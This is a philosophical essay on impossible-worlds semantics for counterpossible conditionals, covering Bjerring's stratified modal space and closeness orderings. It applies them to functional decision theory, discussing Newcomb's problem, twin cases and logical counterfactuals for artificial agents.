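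An intuitionistic world could still satisfy every instance of excluded middle by accident, just as a world could conform to a regularity that isn't a law of nature. But other worlds in its space would lack some instances, and this could make it true that excluded middle isn't valid. Here the spaces do some work, since a single set of sentences can't distinguish a law from an accident. (We would also have to require that what a world says about validity matches its space, which Bjerring doesn't do.)

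The other way is to sort each set of sentences, without labels, under the strongest logic it obeys. If any collection of general inference rules counts as a logic, there is always a strongest one, because a set that obeys two logics also obeys their combined rules. Classical worlds then belong only to the classical group, and every world in the intuitionistic group lacks some instance of excluded middle or breaks some other rule that intuitionistic logic doesn't have. This fits Bjerring's remark that if intuitionistic logic were true, excluded middle would have counterexamples, at least in infinite domains. A defender of partial worlds can use the same idea by ranking worlds that obey L and no stronger logic ahead of the rest.

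So Rasmussen seems to be right that closeness can supply most of the structure, though not with the condition he states. He draws an analogy with physical laws, where we don't need to divide possible worlds into official groups by their laws because we can refer to those laws directly when we measure closeness. He adds that closeness must also handle metaphysical and mathematical suppositions, and that sorting worlds into spaces by their logic doesn't help with these. For example, it doesn't determine which of the worlds where Hobbes squares the circle are closest.

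*In Between Impossible Worlds* (2024) proposes a third approach. It finds questionable consequences both in requiring impossible worlds to be closed under a non-classical logic and in allowing worlds where no logic holds.

### Ranking the worlds

Schoonen tests whether Jago's ordering could supply the closeness that Bjerring's proposal needs. The ordering is based on the number of inference steps to an obvious impossibility, so using it requires a list of obvious impossibilities and a set of inference rules. Schoonen starts with a classical list and classical rules, and considers the conditional "if intuitionistic logic were correct and ¬D were not true, D would be true". This seems to come out true, but it should be false, because intuitionistic logic doesn't let us infer D from the failure of ¬D.

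He suggests that supposing that another logic is correct can change the list, the rules or both. For intuitionistic logic, he proposes taking denials of excluded middle off the list. But intuitionistic logic refutes those denials too, so they should stay. Dropping the rule that takes us from ¬¬D to D would make more sense. Schoonen calls the proposal very speculative, but still thinks the ordering can capture most of what Bjerring wants.

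That looks too optimistic. Schoonen himself notes that the ordering needs worlds that are not closed under deduction, since it counts the steps from one world to a slightly larger one. A world in the intuitionistic space already contains everything that intuitionistic steps could add. Classical steps could add more, but by Glivenko's theorem they never lead from a consistent intuitionistic world to a contradiction. So the ordering does not rank the worlds that matter most for Bjerring's main example.

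Explicit contradictions are a problem for both proposals. In Jago's ordering, all obviously impossible worlds are tied as the most distant. This makes "If snow were white and not white, it would be white" false, although it sounds true. Schoonen answers that people who say such things are usually illustrating how "and" works, so the context holds the rules for "and" fixed. Stratified modal space needs a similar answer. The antecedent doesn't presuppose any particular logic, so the Relative Closeness Condition doesn't apply, and the space of LX includes worlds that contain the conjunction but neither conjunct.

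Context may also limit the Entailment Principle, a common rule in conditional logics that "if A, C" is true whenever C follows from A. Nonvacuists who take counterlogicals seriously have to allow exceptions, so Nolan, in *Counterpossibles, Consequence and Context*, uses conversational context to explain why the rule seems right. In a logic class, people care about what follows from what, so worlds that break the rules of logic count as remote. Elsewhere they may care about other things. If a mathematician was denied tenure after failing to prove a false conjecture, colleagues can sensibly ask what would have happened if the proof had succeeded. They hold the department's habits fixed and let some of the mathematics change.

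The same question arises for Bjerring's principle, even though it concerns a logic that we merely suppose correct. Schoonen imagines a classical logician who insists that excluded middle would hold even if intuitionistic logic were correct, and suggests that in this context it is false that the law would fail. One could instead think that the logician has misunderstood the supposition, and the Relative Closeness Condition fits that view better. Bjerring says that intuition and context largely determine closeness, so he could treat the condition as a default for discussions of what a logic implies, without requiring it in every conversation.

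## Does the objection affect functional decision theory?

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that depends on counterpossibles. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent should ask which output of that function would lead to the best outcome, taking into account anything else that may compute the same function, such as a twin who reasons in the same way or a predictor with an accurate model of the agent.

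A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. If that output is "cooperate", the function could no more have output "defect" than 6288 + 1048 could have equalled something other than 7336. So when the agent compares its options, it must suppose something impossible for every option except the one it will take. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions as FDT's main drawback relative to causal decision theory (CDT), in which the agent considers only what an act would cause. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, agree that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals.

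Bjerring's argument against maximal worlds applies to the conditionals in functional decision theory (FDT) only if we make an extra assumption about what the worlds contain. Deciding which impossible worlds count as closest is a bigger problem for FDT, because its recommendations can reverse depending on the answer.

### A formula with a missing part

CDT has a formal tool for its conditionals, which comes from Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph of what causes what. An operation called "do" sets the variable for the agent's act to some value, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest alone. For FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation called "true", which takes a logical sentence and adjusts the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario where the sentence is true. FDT would then recommend the action a with the highest value of

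E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)).

Here E stands for expectation, V for utility, P for the agent's probabilities and x for its observations. But it isn't clear how to define "true". They instead assume that the agent already has a graph G of logical and mathematical dependencies as well as causal ones, and they reuse Pearl's operation. The agent picks the a with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

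In this formula, FDT(P, G, x) is the name of a variable in the agent's model, so the agent can set it without knowing its actual value. The formula works if the graph is accurate. But an accurate graph has to represent what else would change if the function's output changed, and that is what we wanted a theory of counterpossibles to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares call discovering this structure perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They cite several works on counterpossibles, including Bjerring's, but don't discuss his argument.

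They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims like "the twin prime conjecture is false", even though either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a narrow range of counterpossibles, mostly about how other people's predictions would change, and humans already handle those fairly well.

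The example about mathematicians supports this less than it seems to, because being unsure whether a claim is true is different from supposing a claim one knows to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. A mathematician who knows of no proof of the twin prime conjecture can treat it as possibly false, but one who had a proof would have to suppose something they knew to be impossible. The example has some relevance because an FDT agent starts out unsure of its own output, but a capable agent can follow its own reasoning and become almost certain of what it will do.

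Ordinary conditional probability doesn't help at that point, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why giving the condition a small positive probability isn't enough either. Their example is an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would pay a lot for a reset. The best action therefore looks bad for reasons unrelated to its consequences.

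### The program that always outputs Low

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* shows what can go wrong if we let conditionals with impossible antecedents be trivially true instead of giving a special theory of them. Take a program that always outputs Low. High would earn 3, Med 2 and Low 1. A second program, the chooser, is meant to find the best output. It first searches for a proof, in standard arithmetic, that if the program outputs High (or Med, or Low), the payoff is 3. If it finds none, it repeats the search with the next highest payoff. It returns the first output for which it finds a proof.

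The correct answer is High. But the program provably never outputs Med, so by explosion there is a proof that if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the chooser checks Med before High, it returns Med.

The chooser uses the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false, while vacuism is a view about counterfactuals. But under vacuism the corresponding counterfactual is also true, because the program could not have output Med. A vacuist could reply that agents should choose by some other kind of conditional, but would then need to explain how that conditional works.

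The problem disappears in one important case, when the chooser evaluates its own outputs. Suppose arithmetic proved that the chooser never outputs a. Arithmetic would then also prove that output a earns the top payoff, so the chooser would find a proof that some output earns the top payoff while it was still searching for one. It can't return a, because arithmetic proves that it never does. So it returns a different output that provably earns the top payoff, and it receives that payoff. If instead there is no output that the chooser provably avoids, all the proofs it finds are genuine.

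This result is elegant, but it needs a chooser that can always tell whether a proof exists, which no real program can do. It also covers only definite payoffs. To handle chance, the chooser would have to calculate expected utility while assuming a logical falsehood. Anyone who denies that there are facts about what would have happened, and lets agents use material conditionals while they are still undecided, faces the same risk, because an agent that becomes certain of its choice too early can prove anything about the alternatives.

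### Newcomb's problem and the closest world

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she is right 99% of the time. An agent using functional decision theory (FDT) supposes that the prediction varies with its function's output, so taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) holds the contents fixed, so it calculates that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the chance that the opaque box is full.

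Now suppose that the predictor is perfect and that the agent in fact takes one box and gets $1,000,000. What would have happened if its function had output "two boxes"? In one impossible world, the prediction changes too, and the agent gets $1,000. In another, the prediction stays the same, so the box is still full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The table also covers an agent that in fact takes both boxes.

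| What the agent does | Actual payoff | Payoff from the other output if the prediction changes | Payoff from the other output if the prediction stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| takes two boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Taking one box is better for both agents if worlds where the prediction changes are closer than worlds where it stays the same, and taking two is better for both if the order is reversed. FDT requires the first ordering, but a measure that counts changes to particular facts may well give the second, because keeping the prediction leaves the past and the contents of the box unchanged and requires only a single error by a predictor who never makes any.

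We could instead hold fixed that the prediction is correct. Whether that is reasonable depends on the case. If someone guesses heads and a coin lands heads, the coin would still have landed heads if they had guessed tails. It would be silly to hold fixed that the guess matches the coin and conclude that the coin would have landed tails. We know that the guess doesn't affect the coin, so we hold fixed how the coin landed. FDT needs a similar way to choose which facts to hold fixed when the dependence is logical rather than causal.

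Brogaard and Salerno's measure of closeness doesn't determine whether the agent should take one box or both, because which facts count as background depends on the conversational context. The agent should take both boxes if the contents of the box are a background fact and the predictor's accuracy isn't, and only one if it's the other way round. Baras's objection to leaving this open is especially serious here, because someone who doesn't yet know what to do can't choose the background facts by consulting intuitions about the answer.

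A tie between the two worlds doesn't help either. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (Kocurek 2024) uses a simplified formula that weights each payoff by the probability that it would result if the function had a given output. If the two worlds tie, it is not true that a one-boxer would have got $1,000 by taking two boxes, nor that it would have got $1,001,000. Both weights are zero, so taking two boxes seems worth nothing to the one-boxer. Taking one box likewise seems worth nothing to an agent that in fact takes two, so each agent would conclude that it is already doing the right thing.

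### Does the lemma apply?

Propositional logic treats "the function outputs 'two boxes'" as an atom. A maximal set can contain this sentence and the denial of "the function outputs 'one box'" without breaking any propositional law. Bjerring's lemma, that every maximal inconsistent world contains a simple violation, therefore doesn't apply to such a world, and he says that his argument leaves such cases open.

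The objection does apply if the world must also contain the agent's program and the rules of computation. Suppose the program passes through a finite series of states and ends by outputting "one box". The world contains a description of the starting state, a conditional for each step ("if the computer is in this state, it goes to that one next"), the sentence "the output is 'two boxes'" and the sentence "there are not two outputs". These can't all be true. Because the world is maximal, it must also contain, for each state, either the sentence that the computer reaches it or the negation of that sentence. If it contains any of these negations, take the first state that the computer doesn't reach. The world contains the previous state and the rule that leads from it to this one, but also the negation of this one. If it contains none of the negations, it contains both outputs and the sentence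 that there are not two. In either case, when the rule or the sentence about outputs is written with "not" and "and", the world contains two sentences and the negation of their conjunction.

The semantics would then imply, by Bjerring's reasoning, that some simple law of logic would have failed if the function had output something else. That seems false if we think a different output would have left logic unaffected.

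But a defender of maximal worlds can make the world consistent by leaving out one of the program's instructions, though the agent then runs a different program. Leaving out one of the rules of computation can also make it consistent, but other programs that rely on that rule may then behave differently too, perhaps including the predictor's. Soares and Fallenstein raise nearly the same issue when they ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by producing a different output, and how the violation would affect other algorithms. A partial world could avoid the violation by leaving the intermediate states undecided, but such a world could contain either prediction.

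Bjerring's conditions on closeness don't favour either prediction. His Relative Closeness Condition applies only when the antecedent presupposes that some logic is correct, and "the function outputs 'two boxes'" doesn't. His version of the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition favours worlds that obey classical propositional logic, but both worlds in Newcomb's problem can obey it.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, offer a more recent system with the same limitation. They distinguish worlds that break metaphysical laws but obey classical logic from worlds where classical logic fails. They argue that if gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal, and that we should be able to reason about the case with ordinary logic. So when an antecedent is logically possible, their semantics selects only worlds that obey classical logic. This would let an FDT agent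 draw ordinary conclusions from an impossible output, but their conditions don't determine whether the prediction changes with the output.

### Could the agent have had a different algorithm?

Kocurek questions whether FDT needs counterpossibles. Eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there might have been nine planets. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can mean the function that the agent actually uses, or whichever function the agent would use in the imagined situation. The function the agent actually uses could not have had another output, but the agent could have used another function. Kocurek argues that the second reading is more relevant for most humans, who don't know their own decision algorithm, and that FDT still recommends taking one box under that reading.

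An artificial agent may know its source code, and it might be certain that it would have had the same algorithm whatever its output. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. If it holds, the two readings coincide, and FDT needs counterpossibles after all. But the assumption conflicts with Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, according to which a possible world where the agent runs different code is closer than an impossible world where the same code behaves differently.

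Yudkowsky and Soares considered a version of FDT that asks what would happen if the agent used a different function, and rejected it. They argue that the predictor predicts the output of the agent's actual function, so the agent must still imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently. This argument seems insufficient for Newcomb's problem, because if the agent had had another algorithm since before the prediction, the predictor would presumably have modelled that one.

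The objection is stronger in the case of twins. Two agents in separate rooms receive $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect, and a lone defector receives $1,001,000. Suppose they use the same function but acquired it independently. If one twin had used a different function, the other would still have used the original and cooperated. On the possible reading, FDT therefore recommends defecting. FDT recommends cooperating only if the agent supposes that the shared function itself has a different output, which is impossible.

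A related proposal treats an agent's source code as dependent on its policy, the full rule that maps observations to actions. An agent that sees code A and goes left should think that if its policy had been to go right, it would have seen different code. This avoids impossible worlds, but the closest worlds with different code may differ in other ways that matter. Suppose the agent has learned over many rounds that left yields 10 and right yields 5. An agent that would go right even after that experience might come from a world where right usually yields 100. If the actual agent uses that world to evaluate going right, it will make a bad choice.

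Kocurek also answers Wolfgang Schwarz's worry about probabilities under impossible suppositions. If A and ¬A both have probability 1, they break the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Kocurek replies that the agent's "not" may differ from the theorist's. The agent can be certain of both A and what it calls "not A", while the theorist, who uses classical negation, still assigns probabilities that add up to 1. Kocurek and Jerzak, in *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals*, develop the underlying idea that counterfactuals can shift the interpretation of logical words. This explains how an impossible supposition can make sense without impossible worlds. But Kocurek acknowledges that context has to determine which reinterpretations are reasonable, and in Newcomb's problem it isn't obvious which one would change the prediction as well as the output.

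### Where could the ordering come from?

*Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals* (2017), a LessWrong post, considers whether FDT could simply adopt a paraconsistent logic, so that an impossible output no longer implies everything. It concludes that even a logic that allowed exactly the inferences we find intuitive would be ad hoc without an account of what the conditionals mean. It says that work like Bjerring's looks for such an account, but that the existing ones don't suffice for FDT. Newcomb's problem supports both points, since neither blocking explosion nor adopting Bjerring's semantics determines whether the prediction changes.

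In at least one area, mathematics supplies an ordering. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) studies conditionals about which problems an algorithm could solve. No algorithm can decide which sentences of predicate logic are valid. If one could, an algorithm could also decide which programs eventually halt, but still none could decide which sentences of arithmetic are true. We know this because a machine given all the answers about validity could use them to work out which programs halt, but not which sentences of arithmetic are true.

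Jenny builds worlds from the standard classification of problems by difficulty. The bottom world represents the actual one, and more problems count as solvable in higher worlds. A conditional is true if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its antecedent does. The logical connectives behave classically in every world, so the violations Bjerring describes can't arise, and a conditional with an outright contradiction as its antecedent is still trivially true.

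FDT can't use this ordering directly. The model represents differences in which problems are solvable, but the output of an agent's function on one input is a single fact that the agent can compute. Changing that output doesn't change any problem's place in the classification. Still, Jenny shows that a similarity ordering for counterpossibles can come from a field's own theorems, without appealing to intuitions about similar worlds.

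Jenny also gives a reason to be cautious about replacing impossible suppositions with possible ones. A machine that took a minute over its first step, half a minute over its second and so on would finish infinitely many steps in two minutes. Such a machine seems metaphysically possible, and it could decide many problems that no algorithm can. But if the laws of nature allowed it to decide one of these problems, they would presumably allow it to decide others that are independent of the first in computability theory. So reasoning about such machines gives the wrong answers about which problems would be solvable if another were. The reading of FDT on which the agent has a different algorithm goes wrong in a similar way for independent twins.

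*Operationalizing FDT* tries to construct the missing graph. It starts with an intuitive guess about which logical facts depend on which, then tests the guess using conditional independence, checking whether learning one fact still changes the probability the agent assigns to another once it knows a third. The test works only while the agent is uncertain about the facts. If the agent already knows them, it must either reason from an earlier state in which it didn't, or use another measure, such as how much structure the shortest proofs of two facts share.

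The agent then supposes a different output by cutting the links from anything that determines the output, forgetting what it has observed downstream and setting the output to the new value. The forgetting matters in a case like Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her once they reach town. An agent already in town has to set aside its knowledge of the rescue to treat the rescue as depending on its decision to pay.

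Conditional independence doesn't always determine the direction of dependence. "My algorithm takes one box" and "the opaque box is full" are correlated, and an arrow in either direction fits that correlation equally well. But the contents of the box change with the algorithm's output only if the arrow runs from the algorithm to the box. *Operationalizing FDT* acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities, and predicts that the many other facts in a realistic graph will settle the direction. That may be right, but until they do, the direction depends largely on the initial guess.

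Kocurek doubts that any single ordering or graph suits every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones earn the most utility across typical situations. In Newcomb's problem, this training would favour letting the prediction change with the agent's choice, because agents that reason that way leave with $1,000,000 and the others with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares could welcome this, since they already consider FDT's success at obtaining utility the main reason to accept it. Defenders of CDT would object that the problem merely rewards irrational people, and an ordering selected for its payoffs gives them no independent reason to change their minds.
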